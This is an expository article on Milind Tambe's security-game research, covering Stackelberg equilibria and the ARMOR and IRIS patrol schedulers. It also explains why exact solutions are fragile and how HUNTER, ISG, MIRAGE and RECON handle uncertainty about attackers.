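# Milind Tambe's work on security games under uncertainty about the attacker

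## Security games and why their exact solutions are fragile

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender with too few guards to protect everything and an attacker who studies the guards' routine before choosing one target to strike. It is part of game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. The model produces a set of probabilities that a computer uses to draw each day's guard postings at random. The computer scientist Milind Tambe led the group that turned the model into working software. His Google Research profile, *Milind Tambe*, lists him as a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, where he directs "AI for Social Good", and as a professor of computer science at Harvard.

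Tambe's group, then at the University of Southern California, built two schedulers that security agencies adopted. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes both. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) began choosing checkpoint sites and routes for bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007. IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) assigns undercover air marshals to commercial flights. The US Federal Air Marshal Service put it into limited use in October 2009.

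Before ARMOR, the airport police tried to be unpredictable by rotating their checkpoints and making random changes, but they never kept a checkpoint in the same place two days running. Anyone who saw a checkpoint on Monday knew one road that would be free on Tuesday. Choosing sites uniformly at random removes this pattern but assigns guards to targets that hardly matter. Weighting the choice by the value of each target is better, but Tsai, Rathi and colleagues point out in *IRIS* that it still ignores the attacker's reaction. Once he has seen the weights, he can look for a target where they are too low.

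### Targets, coverage and payoffs

The defender has γ resources, such as dog teams, checkpoints or air marshals, and more than γ targets. Her strategy is summarized by the coverage xᵢ of each target i, which is the probability that a resource protects it. In the simplest version, any resource can protect any target, so the only constraints are that each xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and that they sum to at most γ. Air marshals need extra constraints, because each marshal has to fly a tour that ends where it began.

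Each target carries four payoffs. Write Dᵢᶜ for what the defender gets if the attacker strikes target i and finds it covered, and Dᵢᵘ for what she gets if he finds it uncovered. Aᵢᶜ and Aᵢᵘ are the attacker's payoffs in the same two cases. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so Dᵢᶜ is greater than Dᵢᵘ, and Aᵢᵘ is greater than Aᵢᶜ. The expected payoffs from an attack on target i are then weighted averages:

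Dᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ Dᵢᶜ + (1 − xᵢ) Dᵢᵘ

Aᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ Aᵢᶜ + (1 − xᵢ) Aᵢᵘ

Jain and colleagues illustrate the payoffs with a target that, if attacked, gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10 when it is covered, and the defender −20 and the attacker 30 when it is not. If the target is covered with probability 0.5, the attacker expects 10 and the defender −7.5. The attacker's expected payoff falls to zero only when that probability reaches 0.75, and the defender still expects to lose 1.25 from an attack at that level.

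These formulas depend only on the target that the attacker strikes. If he strikes Terminal 1, the damage is the same whether the dogs were at Terminal 2 or Terminal 3. This simplification made the large problems solvable. By Tsai and colleagues' count, three guards can be placed at ten sites in 120 combinations. The older algorithm behind ARMOR had to give each combination its own probability, while tracking only the coverage of each site takes ten numbers. The older method was infeasible for the marshals, who had tens of thousands of flights a day to protect.

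One player's gain need not equal the other's loss. An attacker caught by the police may still value the publicity, and an attack on a target with great propaganda value may do the defender little harm. This matters a good deal for how the solutions behave.

### Moving first

Because the attacker watches before he acts, Tambe's group modelled the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small game in which committing first is an advantage. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

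| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays a, which gives her a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so he plays c, and the leader gets 1. If she instead commits publicly to choosing between a and b with a fair coin toss, the follower expects one half from either c or d. If he chooses d, the leader gets 2.5 on average.

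Everything hangs on that "if". The follower has no reason of his own to prefer d, and were he to choose c the leader would get only one half. The standard solution of these games settles the matter by stipulation. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), three things hold:

1. The follower replies to every possible commitment with a strategy that is best for him.
2. Where several replies are equally good for him, he takes the one the leader likes most.
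3. The leader, knowing this, commits to the strategy that serves her best.

For any list of coverages in a security game, the targets where Aᵢ(xᵢ) is highest form what Jain and colleagues call the attack set. The defender's payoff is the highest Dᵢ(xᵢ) in that set, and the SSE is the list of coverages that maximizes this payoff.

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Every Stackelberg game has a strong equilibrium, but some have no weak equilibrium, in which he breaks ties against her. The usual defence of the favourable rule is that the defender can shift a small amount of coverage so that the attacker strictly prefers the target she wants him to choose, and her payoff falls by as little as she likes. Korzhyk and colleagues accordingly treat the rule as a technicality that makes the optimum well defined. This is mathematically correct,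 but in practice such a small shift protects her only against errors smaller than the shift itself.

### Two targets and one guard

*Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, by Yin, Jain and colleagues, illustrates this fragility with an example in which the defender has one guard and two targets.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
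|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

The attacker's payoffs are the same at both targets, so he strikes whichever has less coverage. The defender gets 10x₁ if he attacks target 1, which is never below zero, and −10 + 10x₂ if he attacks target 2, which is never above zero. She therefore wants him to attack target 1, with as much coverage there as possible. But he attacks target 1 only if x₁ is no greater than x₂, and she has a single guard to divide, so she can cover it with probability at most 0.5. The SSE covers each target with probability 0.5. The attacker then expects exactly zero from either target, and the SSE assumes he breaks the tie in the defender's favor, so he attacks target 1 and she gets 5.

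Here is what happens to her payoff as the guard's time moves from one target to the other.

| Coverage of target 1 | Coverage of target 2 | Target attacked | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | tie, settled as 1 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 2 | −5.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2 | −5.5 |

The defender's payoff rises smoothly to 5 as she moves coverage away from target 2, then drops abruptly. From the peak, moving 0.01 of coverage back towards target 2 lowers her payoff by 0.1, while moving another 0.01 away lowers it by 10.1. Any further shift away from target 2, however small, makes the attacker switch to that target, leaving her with −5 or slightly less.

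The search for the optimum itself tends to create this problem, whatever the numbers. Suppose the attacker strictly prefers one target. The defender can then raise her payoff by moving coverage there from targets that do not tempt him, since coverage always helps her at the target under attack. She can keep doing this until another target tempts him just as much or she has no more coverage to move. So the exact optimum will usually leave the attacker indifferent between two or more targets, and the defender's predicted payoff depends on which of them he attacks. The small game of rows and columns has the same flaw. If the leader plays a even slightly more than half the time, the follower strictly prefers c, and the leader's payoff falls from 2.5 to about 0.5.

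The attacker's indifference between targets is harmless in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Targets that are equally good for the attacker are then equally bad for the defender, so a small error causes only a small loss. When the tied targets differ in value to the defender, a small error can cause a large loss. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the games in the deployed systems were not zero-sum, so those systems lacked this protection.

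Yin and colleagues warn that a defender who ignores noise can do arbitrarily badly. If the defender's payoffs at target 2 in their example change from 0 and −10 to −990 and −1,000, the SSE and its predicted payoff of 5 stay the same, because the calculation still sends the attacker to target 1. But if an error leads the attacker to choose target 2, she loses about 1,000.

This fragility limits how much the group's own evaluation can show. Using the airport's actual dog-patrol games, Jain and colleagues compared SSE schedules with schedules that gave every terminal the same chance. Three dog teams on the SSE schedule did much better than six on the uniform schedule, earning the defender an average of 1.11 over four games, compared with −1.47. But the scoring assumed that the attacker responded optimally and broke ties in the defender's favour, and the 1.11 could fall sharply if he did not.

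Evidence from the field is more limited. Drug-related offences that the police found at checkpoints rose from 4 in the fifteen months before ARMOR to 30 in 2008. Jain and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints varied over the period. People carrying drugs to an airport are also poor proxies for an attacker who has studied the patrols.

### Where the inputs go wrong

The defender can count on the computed payoff only if she knows the game's payoffs, her guards deliver the planned coverage exactly, and the attacker observes that coverage, perceives it exactly, and chooses the target that is best for him. Any of these conditions can fail, and when the attacker is nearly indifferent between targets, even a small error can change which one he attacks.

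The attacker's payoffs are probably the least certain of the inputs. Jain and colleagues remark that ideally they would come from the attackers; since nobody can get them that way, security experts estimate them from intelligence. ARMOR let the police enter several types of attacker with a probability for each, such as a 20 per cent chance of a well-financed group and an 80 per cent chance of amateurs (a Bayesian security game), but every type still needed exact payoffs. In one test of IRIS on real data, a week of 2,571 flights required 10,284 payoff values, so the designers had the user enter 114 values for attributes of flights and computed the rest. As a result, one misjudged attribute distorts the payoffs of every flight that shares it. Even a tiny error can change which target the attacker strikes. In the two-target game, if he values an unguarded target 2 at 1.01 instead of 1, he expects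 0.005 there and nothing at target 1, so he strikes target 2.

In ordinary police work, patrols don't always go as planned. Yin and colleagues give the example of a dog team that has to leave its terminal for a last-minute cargo inspection, or an extra team that becomes available and goes to another terminal. The attacker may also miss a patrol, or mistake an officer who is walking past for part of one. Yin and colleagues propose an algorithm, RECON, that deals with both execution and observation errors.

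Some attackers may not watch the defender at all. Surveillance takes time and is risky, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that it is hardest where officers work undercover, as air marshals do. Against an attacker who doesn't watch, the defender loses the advantage of moving first, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are each the best reply to the other.

The SSE also assumes that the attacker compares every target correctly and acts on any difference, however small, which is a demanding assumption about a person. Tambe came to think that the original model does not fit some settings at all. In *Developing the Science and Applications of Security Games*, he writes that it assumes a single encounter with a highly strategic adversary about whom the defender has little or no data. Poachers and Los Angeles metro thieves return repeatedly, differ from one another,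 and often take whatever opportunities they find.

A defender who accepts that some of her inputs are wrong still needs a rule for choosing a schedule. If she can assign probabilities to the possibilities, she can choose the schedule with the highest expected payoff. If she cannot, she can use maximin, which chooses the strategy whose worst possible outcome is best. With no limit on where the attacker may strike, maximin would keep her one guard at target 2 permanently, for a guaranteed payoff of 0 instead of a precarious 5. Alternatively, she can use minimax regret, which measures how far each schedule could fall short of the one she would have chosen had she known the truth, and picks the schedule whose largest shortfall is smallest.

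## Unknown attacker payoffs: distributions, intervals and regret

In *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* (2010), Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe tested the standard solution in games where the defender was unsure of the attacker's payoffs. The standard solution did badly, and schedules based on a probability distribution over those payoffs did much better.

### Probabilities over attacker types

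In a Bayesian security game, type s of attacker, with his own set of payoffs, occurs with probability pₛ. He knows his type, while the defender knows only the probabilities. If i(s) is the target that type s finds best when he sees her coverage, she chooses the coverage that maximizes

Σₛ pₛ Dᵢ₍ₛ₎(xᵢ₍ₛ₎)

As in the SSE, each type breaks ties in her favour.

Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, give an example with two targets, one guard and two types of attacker. The defender gets 1 if she covers the attacked target. Otherwise, she gets 0 at target 1 and −1 at target 2. Both types of attacker get −1 for attacking a covered target and 1 for attacking target 1 when it is uncovered. Attacking target 2 when it is uncovered gives type 1 a payoff of 0 and type 2 a payoff of 1. The attacker is type 1 with probability 0.84.

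If the guard is always at one of the two targets, type 1 attacks target 1 when that target's coverage is at most 2/3, and type 2 attacks it when its coverage is at most 1/2. For each combination of responses, the defender can find the best coverage that produces it.

| Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Coverage of target 1 | Defender's best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 1 | at most 1/2 | 0.5 |
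| Target 1 | Target 2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.507 |
| Target 2 | Target 1 | impossible | none |
| Target 2 | Target 2 | at least 2/3 | −0.33 |

The defender does best to cover target 1 with probability 2/3 and accept that type 2 will attack target 2. The SSE is still fragile after adding types, because at 2/3 type 1 is indifferent between the targets. If she covers target 1 slightly more, he also switches to target 2, and her payoff drops from 0.507 to about −0.33.

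Each row of the table is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but there can be too many rows to solve them all. Five targets and 50 types give 5⁵⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10³⁴. The defender cannot deal with the types one at a time, because coverage that steers one type changes what the others do. A shortcut might avoid checking every row, but nobody knows of one that is fast for all such games. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, reports a proof that finding the Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard even when any guard can protect any target, so such a shortcut would also solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems quickly. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) has a similar proof for a broader family of games, which holds even when all the numbers in the game are modest. For the Nash equilibrium of the simple games, Conitzer and his co-authors have an algorithm that seems fast,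 but whether it always is remains open.

### How HUNTER avoids most of the combinations

In *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe (2011) note that a solver for Bayesian games had run at Los Angeles airport for more than three years. But according to Yin and Tambe, no solver at the time could handle more than about 50 types, even when each player had only five actions.

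Their algorithm, HUNTER (Handling UNcerTainty Efficiently using Relaxation), builds combinations of attacker responses one attacker type at a time. For each partial combination, it computes an upper bound on the defender's payoff across all ways of completing it. The bound comes from an easier version of the game, in which a type's response may be a blend of several responses. HUNTER then calculates what the coverage that solves the easier game would earn in the real one. The defender can achieve at least this payoff, so if a partial combination's upper bound is lower, HUNTER can discard every combination that starts with it.

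In the two-type game, HUNTER's first upper bound is 0.56, with target 1 covered with probability 2/3. The defender's actual payoff from this coverage is 0.507. HUNTER then considers which target type 2 attacks. If type 2 attacks target 1, coverage there can be at most 1/2 and the upper bound is 0.5, so HUNTER discards this case because 0.5 is below 0.507. If type 2 attacks target 2, the upper bound is 0.507, which the first coverage already achieves. The search therefore ends without branching on which target type 1 attacks.

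On random games with five actions for each player, HUNTER solved games with 50 types in 17.7 seconds on average, while the two best earlier solvers could not finish one in an hour. With 200 types it took 19 minutes and examined 5,328 partial combinations, where a full list would have had about 6 × 10¹³⁹ entries. HUNTER can also be stopped early for an approximate answer. With 100 types, it took 178 seconds to find the exact optimum, which averaged 60 points, but came within 5 points of it in under 30 seconds. HUNTER is still slow when there are many targets. Games with only ten types but 13 actions for each player took 108 seconds, and the air marshals' problem was far larger.

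A short list of attacker types seldom captures uncertainty about payoffs. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2011), in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, had modelled this uncertainty with continuous distributions, which make the number of types infinite. HUNTER handles these distributions by drawing, say, 100 sets of payoffs and treating each as a type with probability 1/100. It samples errors in execution and observation in the same way, because an error in coverage affects expected payoffs just as a suitable change in the payoffs would. Sampling should also make the defender's expected payoff change less abruptly, since a single sampled type that switches targets moves it by only a hundredth of the difference between the defender's expected payoffs at the two targets.

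Yin and Tambe compared HUNTER with RECON on 30 games with five targets, where coverage and the attacker's perception of it could each be off by up to 0.1. With 100 samples, HUNTER scored higher in all 30 games, by an average of 0.8, while RECON's average score was −5.1. HUNTER was almost certain to do better because they scored both algorithms on average payoff under the distribution that HUNTER samples from, while RECON optimizes for the worst case.

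A more basic objection is that somebody has to supply the distribution. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, argue that in counter-terrorism this can be nearly as hard as assessing the payoffs themselves. The two-type game shows how much a wrong distribution can hurt the defender. Covering target 1 with probability 1/2 earns 0.5 against either type. Covering it with probability 2/3 earns 0.67 against type 1 and −0.33 against type 2, so it is the better choice only if type 1's probability exceeds 5/6, or 0.833. If an expert estimates that probability at 0.84, the defender chooses the 2/3 coverage for an expected gain of 0.007. If the two types are in fact equally likely, she expects 0.17 instead of 0.5.

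### Intervals instead of probabilities

*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) uses intervals instead of probability distributions. An expert gives only a lower and an upper bound for each attacker payoff, and the defender maximizes its worst-case expected payoff within those bounds. Tambe was not an author, though Kiekintveld had worked with him on the Bayesian methods.

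The defender still assumes that the attacker picks the target that is best for him, so she can rule some targets out. For any coverage, the lower and upper payoff bounds give the minimum and maximum that the attacker could expect from each target. Let R be the largest of these minimums. The attacker can always expect at least R from some target, so he will never attack one whose maximum is below R. The remaining targets form what Kiekintveld and colleagues call the potential attack set, and the defender's guarantee is the lowest Dᵢ(xᵢ) in that set.

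In the game where the SSE gives the defender 5 but slightly more coverage of target 1 gives her −5, suppose she knows only that each target, if uncovered, is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 to the attacker. If she covers target 1 with probability 0.45 and target 2 with probability 0.55, the most he can expect at target 2 is 1.2 × 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.01, and the least he can expect at target 1 is 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.45 = −0.01. With slightly more coverage at target 2, he never attacks target 2, and she is guaranteed almost 4.5. Maximin with no limit on the attacker's choice guaranteed her 0.

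To find such a strategy in general, their algorithm, ISG, starts from a guess G at the guaranteed payoff and checks whether the guards can deliver it. There are two ways to make a target safe for the guarantee:

- Cover it well enough that an attack there still leaves the defender with G. This takes coverage of (G − Dᵢᵘ) / (Dᵢᶜ − Dᵢᵘ).
- Cover it well enough that the attacker never chooses it. This takes (Aᵢᵘ − R) / (Aᵢᵘ − Aᵢᶜ), with the upper bounds as the attacker's payoffs.

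(The paper prints both fractions with a stray "1 −" in front.) ISG uses whichever requires less coverage. Since R depends on the coverage, the algorithm tries each target as the one that sets R and gives it just enough coverage to secure G. It then adds the coverage the other targets need, including any needed to stop them from raising R. If the total is no more than the number of guards, G is achievable and the algorithm tries a higher value. Otherwise it tries a lower one. In the example, G = 4 needs coverage of 0.40 at target 1 and 0.51 at target 2, which one guard can provide. G = 5 needs 0.50 and 0.59, which is more than one guard can provide. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values converges on 4.5.

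This is very fast. ISG solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact method needed for 300.

Intervals also did well when a distribution was available. Kiekintveld and colleagues turned each distribution into an interval around its mean and compared ISG with the best sampling method from the earlier Bayesian work, using 300 random games for each of three kinds of distribution. The defender did better with ISG than with the sampling method when the attacker's payoffs were uniformly distributed, and slightly worse when they followed a bell curve. Treating the mean as the exact payoff did poorly throughout. However, the researchers picked the interval width that scored best in each setting, which a defender without a distribution cannot do.

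### Minimax regret

A guarantee is less useful when the intervals are wide. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this in an example with three targets and one guard. At every target, the attacker's payoff lies between 0 and 10 if the target is uncovered and between −4 and 0 if it is covered, so he might attack any of them.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −6 | −7 |
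| Target 2 | 5 | −6 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −5 |

Maximin uses the strategy [1, 0, 0], which keeps the guard at target 1 all the time, because an attack there is the worst outcome. Full coverage improves the result of that attack only from −7 to −6, and it leaves no protection at targets 2 and 3, where a guard would improve the result by 11 and 8 points respectively.

To state minimax regret exactly, write v(x, A) for the defender's payoff from coverage x when the attacker's payoffs are A and he responds optimally. The max regret of x is

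MR(x) = max [ v(x′, A) − v(x, A) ]

where the maximum runs over all payoffs A within the intervals and all alternative strategies x′. The rule picks the x with the smallest MR(x).

The max regret of [1, 0, 0] is 11. Suppose the attacker values target 2 at 10 if it is uncovered and 0 if it is covered, and values the other two targets at 0 if they are uncovered. He attacks target 2, and the defender gets −6. If she had known his payoffs, she would have guarded target 2 instead. He would then have expected 0 from every target, and because ties are broken in her favor, he would have attacked target 2 and she would have gotten 5. Her regret is 5 − (−6) = 11. It cannot be larger, because 5 is her highest payoff in the game and −6 is the lowest she can get with [1, 0, 0].

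Nguyen and colleagues give [0.34, 0.44, 0.22] as the minimax regret strategy, with a max regret of 6.2. An attack on target 2 now leaves the defender with −1.16, so the comparison that gave 11 gives 6.16, and the same comparison for target 3 gives 6.24. But by the paper's definition, 6.2 is too low. Suppose target 1 is worth 2.1 to the attacker uncovered and −4 covered, and the other two are worth almost nothing to him either way. Against [0.34, 0.44, 0.22] he slightly prefers target 1, and the defender gets −6.66. With [0.35, 0.65, 0] she would have diverted him to target 2 and got 1.15, so her regret is about 7.8. The case against maximin still holds after this correction, because her regret is well below 11 and her worst possible payoff is only slightly lower, at −6.66 instead of −6.

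Computing the strategy is difficult because there are infinitely many cases to guard against, each made up of a set of attacker payoffs and an alternative strategy. The group's algorithm, MIRAGE, starts with a random sample of cases and repeats a loop:

1. Find the strategy with the smallest max regret over the sampled cases. Since the sample leaves cases out, this figure is a lower bound on the true minimax regret.
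2. Search all the payoffs within the intervals for the case where that strategy does worst. Its regret there is an upper bound.
3. If the two bounds differ, add the new case to the sample and start again.

The second step uses a local search, which can miss the worst case and so give a bound that is too low. This may explain the figure of 6.2 in the example.

On random games with eight guards and intervals 2 points wide, MIRAGE took about ten minutes and 15 rounds for 50 targets. With 20 targets, it came within 5 per cent of the optimum in nine rounds. ISG handles games hundreds of times larger. The experiments measured running time and regret but did not compare the defender's payoffs under minimax regret and maximin, so only the argument and the three-target example support the preference for regret.

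### Asking experts the right questions

If the regret is still too large, the defender can pay experts to narrow the intervals. In each query, the defender asks an expert whether the attacker's payoffs at one target lie above the midpoints of their intervals. For target 2 in the example, the expert would say whether the attacker's payoff is above 5 when the target is uncovered, and whether it is above −2 when the target is covered. The answers halve both intervals.

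Many such questions waste the analyst's time because the defender would choose much the same coverage whatever the answer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore choose questions by their effect on regret. Their most thorough method, Myopic, recomputes the minimax regret for each of the four possible pairs of answers about every target, then selects the target with the largest average reduction for the next question. A quicker method, Opt-Approx, relies on approximate calculations and the assumption that the answer will rule out the payoffs currently causing the most regret.

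With five targets, Myopic reduced regret fastest but took about 20 times as long as the other methods. With 20 targets, it was too slow to run, and Opt-Approx reduced regret significantly faster than random questions while using about 8 per cent more computing time. These tests used generated games, whereas a real analyst can answer wrongly. One wrong answer puts the true payoff outside the interval, and the bound on regret no longer holds.

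### Between the average and the worst case

| Rule | What the defender must know | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected payoff (HUNTER) | The attacker's possible payoffs and their probabilities | Protection if an unlikely type turns up or the probabilities are wrong |
| Maximin over intervals (ISG) | Bounds on each attacker payoff | Payoff in cases other than the worst |
| Minimax regret (MIRAGE) | The same bounds | Some of the guaranteed payoff, and the ability to solve very large games |

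Maximin is a strong choice when the experts can give narrow intervals. In the two-target game, it gave up half a point out of 5 and removed the danger of a sudden switch. When the intervals are wide, maximin can send the guard to the place where she does the least good, so minimax regret is more sensible. Both interval methods treat the defender's own payoffs as exact and ignore errors in execution and observation. Tambe's group later developed an algorithm called URAC that handles these errors together with payoff intervals.

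Minimax regret also suits uncertainty about things other than payoffs. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) applies it to a defender who does not know the attacker's budget. The resulting strategy had a worst-case regret of 0.05, measured in the probability of a breach, which was lower than that of any strategy tuned to a single assumed budget.

Current work also explores the ground between expected value and worst case. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who face an uncertain payoff X, equal to Xₖ with probability pₖ, and value it at

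ρ(X) = min over q of [ Σₖ qₖXₖ + α(q) ]

Here q is any alternative set of probabilities, and α(q) is a penalty for using it. ρ(X) is the expected payoff if the penalty rules out every q except p, and the worst case if there is no penalty. Sinha's main example sets the penalty at (1/θ) Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), so a larger θ means more aversion to risk. For the gamble in the two-type game, which pays 0.67 with probability 0.84 and −0.33 otherwise, the formula gives 0.42 when θ is 1. The safe payoff of 0.5 is better than the gamble for any θ above about 0.1.

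The defender still needs probabilities, since p is an input. Sinha also models a different kind of uncertainty, about conditions that neither player knows when choosing, such as where the animals will be. But the model does help with the fragility of the SSE. An attacker who dislikes risk may prefer to spread his attacks over several targets. Sinha proves that, under two conditions, such an attacker has exactly one best response to any coverage, and that this response changes gradually as the coverage changes, so the defender no longer depends on favourable tie-breaking. The drawback is again computational, because even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find.

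Sinha tried the model on Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using two patrols and 1,592 GPS positions of elephants grouped into ten targets. As the simulated poachers became more risk-averse, they spread their attacks more widely, and the best patrols concentrated on the places where elephants were most often found. Sinha then computed patrols from the earlier 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. Patrols that allowed for risk aversion did essentially no worse for the defender than patrols that ignored it. Allowing for it helped most when each patrol could visit only one target and the poachers were strongly risk-averse, and made almost no difference when a patrol could visit several.

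## Errors in execution and observation: the RECON algorithm

Even a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs exactly can lose heavily if her guards deviate slightly from the planned coverage or the attacker misjudges that coverage. In the two-target game, either error can turn her predicted payoff of 5 into −5 or worse. RECON (Risk-averse Execution Considering Observational Noise), which Yin and colleagues published in 2011, finds the schedule with the best guaranteed payoff for a defender who can set limits on how large both errors might be.

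Recent theory suggests that the danger is common. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) study Stackelberg games with randomly drawn payoffs. They prove that, with probability one, the leader's best commitment is either a single fixed action or a random mix to which the follower has another, equally good reply that is worse for the leader. The theorem does not cover security games. Their payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered, and random draws would almost never produce that pattern. But the two-target game has the weakness that the theorem describes.

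### Planned, delivered and perceived coverage

RECON distinguishes three coverages at each target: xᵢ, which the defender plans; yᵢ, which her guards deliver; and zᵢ, which the attacker believes he sees. The execution error is at most α and the observation error at most β:

|yᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ α and |zᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ β

If the defender plans to cover a target with probability 0.25 and the execution error is at most α = 0.1, the actual coverage, y, may be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. If y is 0.3 and the observation error is at most β = 0.05, the attacker may believe the coverage is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. The two errors need separate limits because the attacker chooses his target according to this perceived coverage, z, while the defender's payoff depends on y. RECON maximizes her payoff under the most damaging combination of errors within those limits, and it assumes that an attacker who is indifferent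 between targets will choose the one that is worst for her.

To do this, it first works out which targets the attacker might strike. Perceived coverage can differ from planned coverage by up to α + β, so the most and the least that he could expect from target i are

Aᵢ⁺ = min{Aᵢᵘ, Aᵢ(xᵢ − α − β)}

Aᵢ⁻ = max{Aᵢᶜ, Aᵢ(xᵢ + α + β)}

The min and max only keep the perceived coverage between 0 and 1. As in ISG, let R be the largest of the minimums, which here are the Aᵢ⁻. Yin and colleagues show in their first lemma that the attacker might strike target j exactly when Aⱼ⁺ is at least R. In that case, j is his best choice when errors make it look as weak as possible and every other target look as strong as possible.

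The second lemma gives the defender's guarantee. At a target that the attacker might strike, the delivered coverage could be as low as xᵢ − α, which leaves her with

Dᵢ⁻ = max{Dᵢᵘ, Dᵢ(xᵢ − α)}

The defender's guarantee is the lowest Dᵢ⁻ among the targets the attacker might strike. It can be no higher, because a shortfall in coverage that lowers her payoff at a target also makes that target look more attractive to him, so he may strike it when her payoff there is lowest.

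Without the lemmas, checking a single schedule would require a search over every possible set of errors. With them, the whole problem becomes one mixed-integer linear program, in which all the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Write G for the guarantee, and let qᵢ be 1 if the attacker might strike target i and 0 if he cannot. The program maximizes G subject to

R = maxᵢ Aᵢ⁻

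Aᵢ⁺ ≤ R − ε + M qᵢ

G ≤ Dᵢ⁻ + M (1 − qᵢ)

Σᵢ xᵢ ≤ γ, with each xᵢ between 0 and 1

Here M is a very large number and ε a tiny one. When qᵢ is 0, the second line forces target i to look worse than R, and the third line does not limit G. When qᵢ is 1, the second line has no effect, and the third line keeps G from exceeding the defender's worst payoff at target i. The defender can therefore ignore a target only if she has covered it well enough to deter the attacker.

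RECON matches the older rules at two extreme settings of α and β. With α = β = 0, it returns the SSE, apart from the small amount of coverage needed to break ties. With α = 0 and β = 1, the attacker may believe anything about the coverage and so may attack any target, which makes RECON equivalent to maximin. With α = 1, the delivered coverage can be anything regardless of the plan, so every schedule is equally bad.

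### The two-target game with errors

In the two-target game, the defender wants the attack to fall on target 1, and the attacker strikes whichever target he thinks has less coverage. To keep him away from target 2, she must make it look better guarded even when both errors go against her:

x₂ − (α + β) > x₁ + (α + β)

Since x₁ and x₂ sum to 1, she must plan less than 0.5 − α − β at target 1. When the attack comes, the delivered coverage there may be lower still, by α. Each unit of coverage at target 1 is worth 10 to her, so the guarantee that she can approach is

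10 (0.5 − α − β − α) = 5 − 20α − 10β

This holds if α + β is below 0.5. If the formula gives a negative number, the guarantee is 0, because she loses nothing when target 1 is attacked while unguarded.

| Execution error α | Observation error β | Coverage planned for target 1 | RECON's guarantee | Worst case of the SSE schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | just under 0.4 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just under 0.4 | 3 | −6 |
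| 0.1 | 0.1 | just under 0.3 | 2 | −6 |

Both execution error and observation error force the defender to move planned coverage from target 1 to target 2. She loses twice as much from execution error because it can also take coverage away from target 1 on the day of the attack, while observation error changes only what the attacker believes.

The exact factor of two is specific to this game. *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games*, a workshop paper by Jain, Yin and colleagues from the same year, works through a game with five targets and one guard. Without errors the defender gets −0.31. An observation error of 0.02 lowers her guarantee to −0.49, and an execution error of the same size lowers it to −0.60. Most of the difference between the two lower figures arises because an execution error can remove 0.02 of coverage from the attacked target, where full coverage is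 worth 5 points.

### Tests on random games

Yin and colleagues tested RECON on games with random payoffs between −10 and 10 and one guard for every five targets, averaging over 39 trials. They compared it with maximin, with a solver for the SSE, and with COBRA, a solver built for human attackers who may settle for slightly less than the best target. With 80 targets and both errors at up to 0.1, the worst-case payoffs were:

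| Method | Defender's worst-case payoff |
|---|---|
| RECON | −0.7 |
| Maximin | −4.1 |
| SSE solver | −8.0 |
| COBRA | −8.4 |

RECON was bound to come first because it maximizes the score being compared, but the margins are large. The SSE schedule was the most sensitive to small errors. Its predicted payoff of 2.9 fell to −7.0 when the errors were only 0.01, and making them ten times larger lowered it by just one more point. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) explains this pattern by arguing that errors matter mainly when they change which of the tied targets the attacker chooses. When dozens of targets are tied, even a tiny error can lead him to attack the one where the defender loses most.

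The tests probably make the SSE look worse than it would in practice, because the errors at different targets are independent and the delivered coverage need not add up to the number of guards. With 80 targets and 16 guards, the worst case can therefore include an extra 0.1 of coverage at 79 targets, equivalent to almost eight guards the defender does not have. Random payoffs are also a weak substitute for real ones. *GUARD* (2025), which builds test games from public data, gives theoretical results on the limits of random games as benchmarks.

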